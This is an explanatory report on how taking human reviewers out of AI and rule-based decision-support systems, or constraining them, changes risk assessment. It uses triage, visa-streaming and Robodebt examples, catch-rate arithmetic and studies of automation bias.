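# How Deployment Without Human Oversight Changes the Risk Assessment of AI Decision-Support Systems

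## Advice, decisions and human oversight

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Judges receive estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, radiologists receive software readings of scans, and universities receive rankings of applicants. Some of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases, while others apply rules written by people. The difference matters little for most questions about oversight.

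Risk assessments of AI decision-support systems usually assume that the person who receives the output, such as a judge or doctor, can notice a wrong score and decide otherwise. That assumption no longer holds if the organisation later lets the score take effect automatically or tells its staff to follow it, even though the software is unchanged. How much this matters depends on how many errors people were catching, which few organisations know.

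### One triage score, four deployments

In a hypothetical hospital, emergency department software combines each new patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and main complaint into an urgency score from 1 to 5. The hospital could use this score in at least four ways.

A hospital with triage software could show the software's score to the triage nurse, who may consult or ignore it before deciding the patient's place in the queue. It could require the nurse to open the score before deciding, but leave the nurse free to disagree. It could let the score determine the patient's place unless the nurse gets a senior doctor's permission to override it. Or it could remove the nurse from triage, so that patients enter their details at a kiosk and the software assigns their places in the queue.

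Decision authority is the power, in law and in practice, to settle the outcome of a case, which here is the patient's place in the queue. A nurse has that authority whether consulting the score is optional or required. Under the permission rule, the nurse shares it with the senior doctor, and the score determines the patient's place whenever neither of them acts. The kiosk's decisions are fully automated, meaning they take effect without anyone examining the individual case. The managers who bought the kiosk remain answerable for it.

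Use of a system is mandatory when staff must consult or follow its output, or when the people affected cannot refuse it. This is separate from whether the system is fully automated. For example, a kiosk that patients can bypass by asking for a nurse is automated but optional, while the permission rule is mandatory even though a nurse meets every patient.

The timing of human oversight matters as much as its presence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS puts most weight on the period before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm then. This report uses "human review" more narrowly, to mean that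 a person examines the output in an individual case and can change the outcome before it takes effect. A doctor who discovers after two hours that a system ranked a waiting patient too low can correct the queue but cannot undo the delay. Appeals, complaints and audits also happen after the output has taken effect. They work well where an organisation can reverse the harm, for instance by repaying a benefit that it wrongly withheld, and badly where the delay itself is the harm.

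Monitoring means checking the system as a whole. The hospital might compare scores with final diagnoses once a month and discover that the software ranks elderly patients with infections too low. A nurse who sees one patient at a time could easily miss that pattern, but the monthly comparison comes too late to help the patients included in it. The term "human oversight" covers case review, monitoring and the power to switch the system off, so an assessor learns very little from a form that uses it without specifying which of these the organisation will provide.

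### Authority on paper and authority in practice

Staff who have the authority to override a system's recommendations may rarely use it. The EDPS describes two common reasons. Staff may fear the consequences if they override a recommendation that later proves correct, and they may feel unqualified to challenge software that works on specialised data. Where a person accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent in effect to an automated one and calls it "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to start from a "presumption of automation by default" and design their oversight accordingly.

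From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, ran visa applications through a "streaming tool" that labelled each one green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) describes the tool as a database that gave points for nationality, for immigration abuses linked to similar applicants over the previous 12 months, and for details such as occupation, age and travel history. An officer then decided whether to grant the visa. On paper, the decision was entirely the officer's, and the Home Office told inspectors that the colour only indicated risk.

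The colour did, however, affect how much time officers had for each application and how closely they had to examine it. David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, had examined the visa centre in Croydon three years earlier. Bolt (2017) reported in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that managers there expected an officer to decide 75 green visit applications a day, or 35 amber, or 25 red. Over a seven-hour day, that allows less than six minutes for a green application and about seventeen for a red one. Staff also recalled that when somebody temporarily deleted one question from the tool, some applications that would normally have come out green came out amber, so officers had to scrutinise them more closely.

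Disagreeing with the colour also took extra effort. By the time of the second inspection, an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when no further checks or adverse information stood against it. Officers did not need this approval to agree with the colour. This rule is similar to the hospital's permission rule.

Did the officers still decide? Bolt's figures for visit visas at Croydon in January and February 2017 allow a partial answer.

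| Colour | Applications | Share granted | Decisions expected per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 25 |

Officers granted nearly half of the red applications, so the label did not determine the outcome. In 2020 Bolt was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, and he had watched one officer grant two linked red applications after checking the evidence on employment and income. He was less sure that officers were judging every green application on its merits. For visitors from African countries, the grant rate for green applications at Croydon had reached 99.5%.

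A rate like that doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed applications. If the tool sorted applicants almost perfectly, careful officers and officers who barely looked would both grant nearly all the green applications. Rechecking a sample of the green applications that officers had granted would distinguish the two, but the mandatory checks that Bolt described in 2017 left those out. He warned that the tool might become a "de facto decision-making tool", which the Home Office strongly disputed. The evidence supports his warning as a risk, especially for green applications, but doesn't show how often this happened.

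The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning organisation, brought a legal challenge against the tool. Its barristers argued that the use of nationality was direct race discrimination, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). They also described a feedback loop in which applicants of "suspect" nationalities were refused more often, and those refusals then helped to keep the nationalities on the suspect list. In the Home Office's *Network consolidation ICIBI formal response*, officials had presented nationality as one of several objective criteria, taken from a list that ministers had authorised under equality law. In *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), the legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto quotes the department's defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".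 The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the hearing, so no judge ruled on whether allocating applications had in effect become deciding them.

The same argument continues over the tool's successor, which routes applications as "complex" or "non-complex". The Home Office's staff guidance, *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023), states that the routing "is not automated decision making" and forbids officers to base their assessment on it. Junior officers, who handle only non-complex cases, may grant a visa but not refuse one, and if they have doubts they must pass the application to a more senior colleague. The rule therefore requires a second person to be involved before a refusal but not before a grant. The Home Office has welcomed inspectors' finding that the new tool generally routed work accurately.

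Accurate routing reduces the number of applications sent to the wrong stream but does little for those that are still misrouted. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, reports that the tool routed 21.2% of about 4.2 million visit applications as complex between January 2024 and June 2025. Officers had daily targets of 22 to 35 decisions on complex cases and 35 to 80 on non-complex ones. The inspectors accepted that the tool made the work more efficient but concluded that routing affects how much scrutiny an application receives. Both the department and its critics can be right, since a tool may determine how carefully officers decide without making any decisions itself.

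### Hazard, likelihood, severity and remaining risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm. In the triage example, one hazard is a score that places a patient with a heart attack behind patients with sprained wrists. Likelihood is the chance that the hazard leads to harm, and severity is how bad that harm would be. Risk combines the two, so a rare error that kills can be a greater risk than a common one that delays someone by twenty minutes. Remaining risk, which engineers usually call residual risk, is the risk left after safeguards such as human review are in place.

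Suppose, as an invented example, that the score is equally accurate in all three settings and places 20 of every 1,000 patients too low in the queue. A nurse who is free to decide spots and corrects 15 of these errors, leaving 5 patients in the wrong place. Under the permission rule, the same nurse spots the same 15 but, on a busy shift, asks the senior doctor about only 8 of them, so 12 patients stay in the wrong place. With the kiosk, all 20 stay there.

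Nurses also sometimes overrule a correct score. If the free nurse also moves 16 correctly placed patients too far down, 21 patients per 1,000 end up too low in the queue, one more than with the kiosk. On that count alone, removing the nurse would make the queue slightly safer. A hospital can only tell whether its nurses prevent more of these errors than they cause by measuring both.

A change in the system's role can alter the severity of harm as well as its likelihood. A nurse who ranks a patient wrongly may notice the patient getting worse half an hour later and correct the ranking. With nobody beside the kiosk, the same wrong score may stand for longer and do more damage. The change can also introduce hazards that were not relevant to the first assessment, such as a patient being unable to use the touchscreen.

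### Why a classification cannot replace an assessment

Risk classification places a system in a legal or administrative category that determines which requirements apply to it. Risk assessment analyses what harm a particular deployment could cause, and how likely and severe that harm would be. An official can often classify a system from a one-page description, but an assessor needs to know who sees the output at the site, how much time they have, and what happens when they disagree with it.

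A simple grid for classifying AI systems can miss differences in oversight that affect how many errors go uncorrected. *Classifying AI Systems*, a paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a survey in which respondents sorted systems using such a grid. In one version, the rows ran from systems that need a person at every step, through those that flag information and those that recommend a decision, to those that carry a decision out. The columns rated the impact of the decision as low, medium or high. The triage score has high impact, since a wrong place in the queue could lead to death. With a nurse at the desk, it counts as a recommendation whether the nurse may consult it, must consult it or needs permission to depart from it. Only the kiosk falls in a different row. Yet in the invented figures, the permission rule alone raised the number of uncorrected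 errors from 5 to 12. A regulator with thousands of systems to sort needs something about as coarse as this grid, but an organisation makes a mistake if it treats its cell in the grid as evidence of what happens on its own premises.

Classifications can also rest on untested assumptions about what staff will do. Palmiotto cites a European Commission presentation that rated automated case-management systems as low risk because officials who received an unsuitable case would redirect it by hand. Palmiotto counters with the example of hospital triage, where a patient given a green code instead of a red one may be seriously harmed even though staff make every later decision. Whether officials do redirect misrouted cases is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between offices that run the same software.

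Many classifications depend on intended purpose, meaning the use, users and conditions for which the provider says a system is meant. A provider that sells a triage score as an aid for trained nurses has probably tested it with trained nurses. If a hospital then installs the system in a touchscreen kiosk that patients use without a nurse, the evidence of the software's accuracy on past patients still applies, provided that patients enter the same information a nurse would have recorded. Evidence about how often nurses corrected the score no longer applies, nor does any estimate of harm that relied on those corrections. The hospital therefore needs a new assessment, even though the code is unchanged. It would also need one if it added a nurse to an automated queue, because the nurse would introduce delays and new errors as well as corrections.

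A system's role can change without an announcement. Bolt found that Croydon had between two and six managers in post from July 2016 to January 2017, although the agreed number was eight. In January and February 2017, officers there made more than 3,600 visit decisions that went against the colour rating, and a manager was supposed to check each one. The unfilled vacancies alone would have made any risk assessment that relied on those checks out of date.

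## How much risk a human reviewer removes

Like the triage nurse, any reviewer prevents some wrong outcomes and causes others. If a system's outputs are either right or wrong, an organisation can calculate how good its reviewers have to be for review to do more good than harm.

### Wrong outcomes with and without review

Let N be the number of cases and e the system's error rate, meaning the share of its outputs that are wrong. If every output takes effect without review, the expected number of wrong outcomes is Ne.

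The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, so Ne(1 − d) of them still take effect. The system also produces N(1 − e) correct outputs. The reviewer wrongly changes a share q of these, the false override rate, and so adds N(1 − e)q wrong outcomes. With review, the expected total is therefore

N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)q].

Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year using software that is wrong in 4% of cases, which would produce 4,000 wrong decisions without human review. If the office's officers catch 40% of these errors but wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs, they correct 1,600 decisions and introduce 960 new errors. That leaves 3,360 wrong decisions, so review removes 640, or 16% of the original total. A risk assessment that counted only the errors caught would put the reduction at 1,600.

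Review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when officers correct as many errors, N × e × d, as they introduce, N × (1 − e) × q. This happens when the catch rate is d = (1 − e)q/e, which is 24% for this office. The table below compares different software used by the same officers, who have a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 1%.

| Software's error rate | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review | Catch rate needed to break even |
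|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 6,900 | 9% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 3,360 | 24% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 2,180 | 49% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,590 | 99% |

Once the error rate has fallen to 1%, the officers add 590 wrong decisions a year, and they would have to catch 99% of the software's errors to break even. They are as good at their work as before, but they have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. This is the main arithmetical argument for removing human review from an accurate system, and it depends heavily on the false override rate. If the officers wrongly changed only 0.1% of correct outputs, the break-even catch rate at the same 1% error rate would be about 10%.

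The break-even condition means that review reduces the number of wrong decisions whenever reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. With the original software, the benefits officers change 2,560 outputs a year, and 1,600 of those changes are improvements. An organisation can check this condition by re-examining only the cases its reviewers changed, without knowing the error rate or the catch rate. But it needs those rates to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, because missed errors are among the outputs nobody changed.

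Reviewers who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones override both at the same rate, so d equals q. In that case, review helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

All of this assumes that someone can establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, where it is unclear whether an employer's reviewer has to accept the software provider's idea of a fair decision, and where the accepted answer may change over time. The same change by a reviewer could count as a catch under one standard and a false override under another.

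Reviewers' accuracy when working alone also does not determine the catch rate. An officer who decides 95% of all claims correctly may do much worse on the claims that the software gets wrong, since a missing document or a contradictory date can mislead both. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes correlated errors, such as when people defer uncritically to a wrong output, as the most dangerous kind of failure. It recommends measuring how often the person and the system together detect a problem.

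### Weighting errors by severity

A count of wrong decisions gives the same weight to a payment that is slightly too low as to a refusal that leaves a family without income. Suppose the benefits office's improved software makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 claims, of which 100 are grave and 900 minor. The officers readily notice when a family is about to lose its income, so they catch 80 of the grave errors but only 90 of the minor ones. They also wrongly change 990 correct outputs, all with minor consequences.

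These officers increase the number of wrong decisions from 1,000 to 1,820, and their overall catch rate is 17%, far below the required 99%. But if one grave error does as much harm as 20 minor ones, they reduce the total harm from the equivalent of 2,900 minor errors to 2,200.

The break-even catch rate can be adjusted for severity by multiplying it by the average severity of the errors reviewers introduce and dividing by the average severity of the errors they correct. Here that lowers the threshold from 99% to about 10%, which the officers' catch rate exceeds.

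This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a grave error counts as much as 20 minor ones. The officers are worth keeping as long as it counts for more than about 11, and no one can settle with statistics whether it does. The second is that the officers' own mistakes are minor. If 37 or more of their 990 false overrides had grave consequences, the benefit would disappear. An organisation that defends human review by citing disasters its staff have averted therefore also needs to check whether they have caused any.

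### The credit that engineers give to human intervention

Engineers in older fields also have to decide how much a person who can step in reduces risk. Car engineers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It requires them to rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) quotes the standard as defining controllability through the "timely reactions of the driver".

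*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how engineers score an event by adding its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity goes up to 3 and exposure up to 4. Controllability runs from 0, where drivers can generally avoid the harm, to 3, where avoiding it is difficult or impossible. A total of 10 puts the event at level D, which brings the strictest safety requirements, while 9 means level C, 8 level B and 7 level A. Events with a lower total, or a zero on any scale, receive no level.

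A steering fault that could kill has a severity of 3, and in everyday driving its exposure is 4. If drivers can easily correct it, controllability is 1, and the total of 8 puts the fault under level B. If nobody is driving, controllability is 3 and the same fault falls under level D. At automation level 3 and above, where the car does the driving under at least some conditions, controllability will generally rise to 3, because the person inside may be blind or may never have learned to drive. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that engineers must then re-analyse components carried over from conventional vehicles, because these must meet stricter requirements than they were designed for. Similarly, a hospital that moves its triage score from the nurse's desk to a kiosk must re-analyse the score against stricter requirements.

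The definition of controllability assumes an attentive driver, so Shinde and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot apply it directly to driverless vehicles. They propose instead to assess how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup mechanism in time. Their proposal is not part of the standard. Under it, a manufacturer could claim credit for a backup only by stating the conditions, the sample size, what counts as a failure, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate. They also distinguish the intended capability of the design from the capability that tests support.

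A claim about human reviewers could meet the same conditions. Suppose the benefits office slipped 30 wrong outputs into its officers' work and the officers caught 12. The estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. The lower end would be only just above the 24% needed to break even.

Process safety engineers, who work on chemical plants and refineries, also assume that people reduce risk only to a limited extent. They estimate the risk without a given safeguard, compare it with the risk they can tolerate, and decide how much of the gap the safeguard closes. By a common rule of thumb, an operator who responds to an alarm reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most, which is a catch rate of 90%. Engineers usually assume a reduction that large only when the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do, and there is enough time to do it.

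An official who reviews scores rarely works under such conditions. The plant operator hears an alarm and the driver feels the car drift, but a wrong benefits decision usually looks like a correct one, so the officer has to discover the error before acting on it. Crediting such a reviewer with 90%, or any other figure, would require evidence from the reviewer's own task.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

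Policymakers seldom ask for evidence that people can provide the oversight that policies require or recommend. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms and found that few cite any such evidence. The documents comprise 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular output, which is close to human review as defined here. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

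Green argues that most research suggests they cannot. A ban on "solely" automated decisions does not cover the many systems where a person nominally decides, and it may encourage agencies to add someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites several experiments in which participants who departed from an algorithm's advice usually made matters worse. Green also notes that none of the documents defines "meaningful" involvement, and that explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong. The EDPS likewise considers many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems too optimistic.

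One reason to expect reviewers to perform poorly is that agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging somebody else's prediction can also be harder than making one's own, especially if the reasoning behind it is hidden.

Green's second charge is that the policies create "a false sense of security". Officials who believe that a reviewer will catch a tool's errors may adopt one they would otherwise have rejected, and they can then blame the reviewer for its errors. When police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the city's police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, a detective who rejected nine out of ten wrong matches would still accept 96 wrong matches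 in every 1,000 searches.

Green's survey establishes well what policies require. The argument about human performance rests on a review of other people's studies, which Green does not pool into an estimate of the catch rate or the false override rate. The results are also mixed. Green notes, for instance, that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. People often fail as reviewers, which is a good reason to demand evidence before relying on them, and Green wants agencies to produce that evidence before they adopt an algorithm. But frequent failure elsewhere does not show that reviewers would fail in a particular office.

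### Experiments that pool human and machine performance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in most decision support.

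The average combines opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One experiment in that analysis shows how much the task matters. Participants used the same interface, with an AI that was right 73% of the time, to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

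These percentages give minimum values for the catch rate and the false override rate. For the birds, the AI was wrong in 27% of cases and the combination in 10%, so people must have corrected the AI in at least 17% of cases, a catch rate of at least 63%. For the hotel reviews, the AI was wrong in 27% of cases and the combination in 31%. Even if people caught none of the AI's errors, they must have changed correct answers to wrong ones in at least 4% of cases. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the false override rate was at least 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

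Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, which produces text, images or code and now does much of the work that people oversee. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since covered 420 papers on generative systems, nearly all of them new to the analysis. The pattern was the same, with people using AI outperforming people alone by 0.53 but falling short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better performer also rests on 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experimenters did not test the AI alone.

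If an organisation already has a system more accurate than its staff, these results are evidence against having a person make the final decision on every case. But the results are averages across experiments that differ greatly, some of which measured speed or creative quality rather than accuracy. A standardised average is also a poor guide to how serious the errors were, so the benefits officers who prevented the worst errors could look like a failure in this kind of analysis. An organisation that has no AI yet would care more about how people with AI compare with people alone, and that comparison favours the combination.

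### Whether people correct biased advice

Many policies rely on human reviewers to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the researchers paid the professionals based on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

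The researchers randomly assigned 460 participants to work without AI, 474 to use a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 to use a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic one.

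Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that participants often ignored the AI's advice, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants picked the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences about applicants, whichever AI system they had. This weak reliance on the AI still shifted the overall pattern of choices towards its bias.

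Reviewers like these resemble the officers whose catch rate equals their false override rate. They intervene often, so a manager who looked only at how often they disagreed with the software would think the review was working. The pay scheme complicates the comparison, though. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, so participants who wanted to avoid discrimination had to act against their own financial interest. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the experiment, recommends such guidance and data that show decision-makers their own performance and possible biases.

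Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of certain races. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences. This is some evidence that preparation helps, but a reduction of that size would leave most of the bias in place.

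### Workload, training and interface

The share of AI errors that human reviewers catch varies widely, which implies that people's limits as reviewers are not fixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public on identification tasks in which an AI sometimes gave wrong advice. On easy tasks, the cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). Both groups resisted more than four-fifths of the errors. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may differences in age, selection and motivation.

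Reviewers do much worse when errors are hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, and some of its finished work contained defects with no visible sign of trouble. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, human review helps accurate systems even less, because systems that rarely fail visibly give reviewers few reminders to look closely. Participants who missed a defect often remained highly confident, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

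Who takes part in an experiment also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by working faster and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used specialists on tasks from their own field. When specialists doing realistic work did show the bias, it was much weaker. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but they weaken any argument that applies results from online workers directly to professionals.

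Organisations can control several of the conditions that affect human review, most obviously workload. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when other demands occupy their attention. Counting errors may not reveal this effect. In an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice spoiled about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the errors larger.

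How much risk a reviewer removes also depends on how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The Home Office similarly made disagreement harder by requiring visa officers to get a manager's approval to go against certain colour ratings. Such a rule may still be sensible where false overrides are the bigger problem, because it discourages those too.

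Green accepts that training can reduce automation bias, though not eliminate it. A partial reduction can be enough, because a reviewer doesn't have to catch every error to be worth keeping. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, for example, the benefits officers would become worth keeping if training raised their catch rate from 40% to 50%, provided that it did not also make them override more correct outputs.

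Changes to the interface have had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which over-reliance fell when people recorded their own decision before seeing the system's recommendation, a method Green also considers promising. It also reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but can increase it in other cases. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one people gained more from AI that provided them.

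A clearer display can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found in user studies that people missed small but important errors when an agent's actions appeared as a long list of steps. The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An organisation that gave its reviewers such an interface and then raised their daily targets to match the new speed could easily catch a smaller share of errors than before.

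Perhaps the most useful change is to stop asking reviewers to check everything. In interface design workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers did not measure how many errors participants caught, but this preference is consistent with the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations where people and AI handled different parts of the work tended to perform better.

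The formula shows how large the gain could be. Suppose that the benefits office's original software can flag 10,000 of the 100,000 claims as doubtful, and that these contain 2,400 of its 4,000 errors. The error rate among flagged claims is then 24%, so officers who wrongly change 1% of correct outputs need to catch only about 3% of the errors to break even. If they review only these claims and catch 40% of the errors, they correct 960 and introduce 76, leaving 3,116 wrong decisions in total. That is 244 fewer than when the officers reviewed every claim, for a tenth of the work, and they could use the time saved to look more closely. However, the other 1,600 errors would take effect unreviewed, so the office would have to find out how many of those were serious.

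## New hazards from full automation and mandatory use

Even if the benefits office knew how serious each unreviewed error was, it would not know the full risk, because many errors can have the same cause. An officer who misunderstands the rules on self-employment gets the self-employed claims on one desk wrong, but software with the same mistake gets every self-employed claim wrong until somebody corrects it.

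### One fault in every similar case

Two hypothetical offices each decide 100,000 claims a year. At the northern office, unrelated slips make 1% of decisions wrong, so the yearly number of errors stays close to 1,000 and almost never leaves the range from 900 to 1,100. The southern office's software makes no such slips, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a change in tax forms will make it wrong about all 10,000 self-employed claimants. Its expected number of errors is also 1,000 a year, but they all fall in the bad years. An appeals team that can handle 1,500 cases a year would keep up in the north, but would need almost seven years to clear the errors from one bad year in the south.

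The number of people a fault reaches is the number of decisions per week, times the share of cases it affects, times the number of weeks until somebody fixes it. Full automation usually raises the number of decisions per week, often by a lot.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme involved no machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which described "a system of business rules" that was extremely rigid.

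*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Tasmanian Times's reprint of the Commission's overview, describes how the scheme calculated debts. DHS compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared to DHS. If the two differed, DHS told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period. For each fortnight in which the averaged income was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. DHS then demanded the money back, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

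Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then found a job and earned A$2,000 in each of the next 13. Averaging the year's income gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, despite having declared everything correctly. Australian law based entitlement on actual earnings in each fortnight, so the calculation was both legally and arithmetically wrong for anyone with irregular earnings, which many people on benefits have.

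Before the scheme, DHS officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. After the full online launch in September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week. By its own figures, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people by 27 January 2017, equivalent to about five years of manual reviews. A fault that took ten weeks to discover would have affected fewer than 4,000 files at the old pace and 200,000 at the new one.

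DHS stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, after legal challenges in the Federal Court. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but according to a summary of the Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved. Refunds could not reverse all the harm. The mothers of two young men who were caught up in the scheme and died by suicide gave evidence to the Commission.

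Officials chose averaging, and DHS also used it on a large scale in a manual programme that began in July 2015. But IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. People made the mistake, and automation let it reach far more recipients before anyone stopped it. People can also repeat a fault if a manual or training course contains it.

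A shared fault is easier to correct than scattered errors, because an organisation can fix it everywhere with a single change. The organisation can often also find the people affected by searching its records for everyone the faulty rule applied to. Finding them is much harder when the errors are unrelated human mistakes.

### Facts that the designers did not foresee

A patient arriving at an automated triage kiosk may have stopped taking heart medication the day before. A nurse who heard this could act on it even if no form asked about it. At the kiosk, the patient can report it only if the designers included a question about it, and the answer can affect the triage score only if they gave it weight.

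In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe how managers who automate front-line work lose their staff's discretion to handle situations that the rules don't cover or leave unclear. Managers normally delegate this discretion along with the job of applying the rules, but software only applies the rules. Managers may not have realised how much they relied on the discretion, because good staff use it without reporting it.

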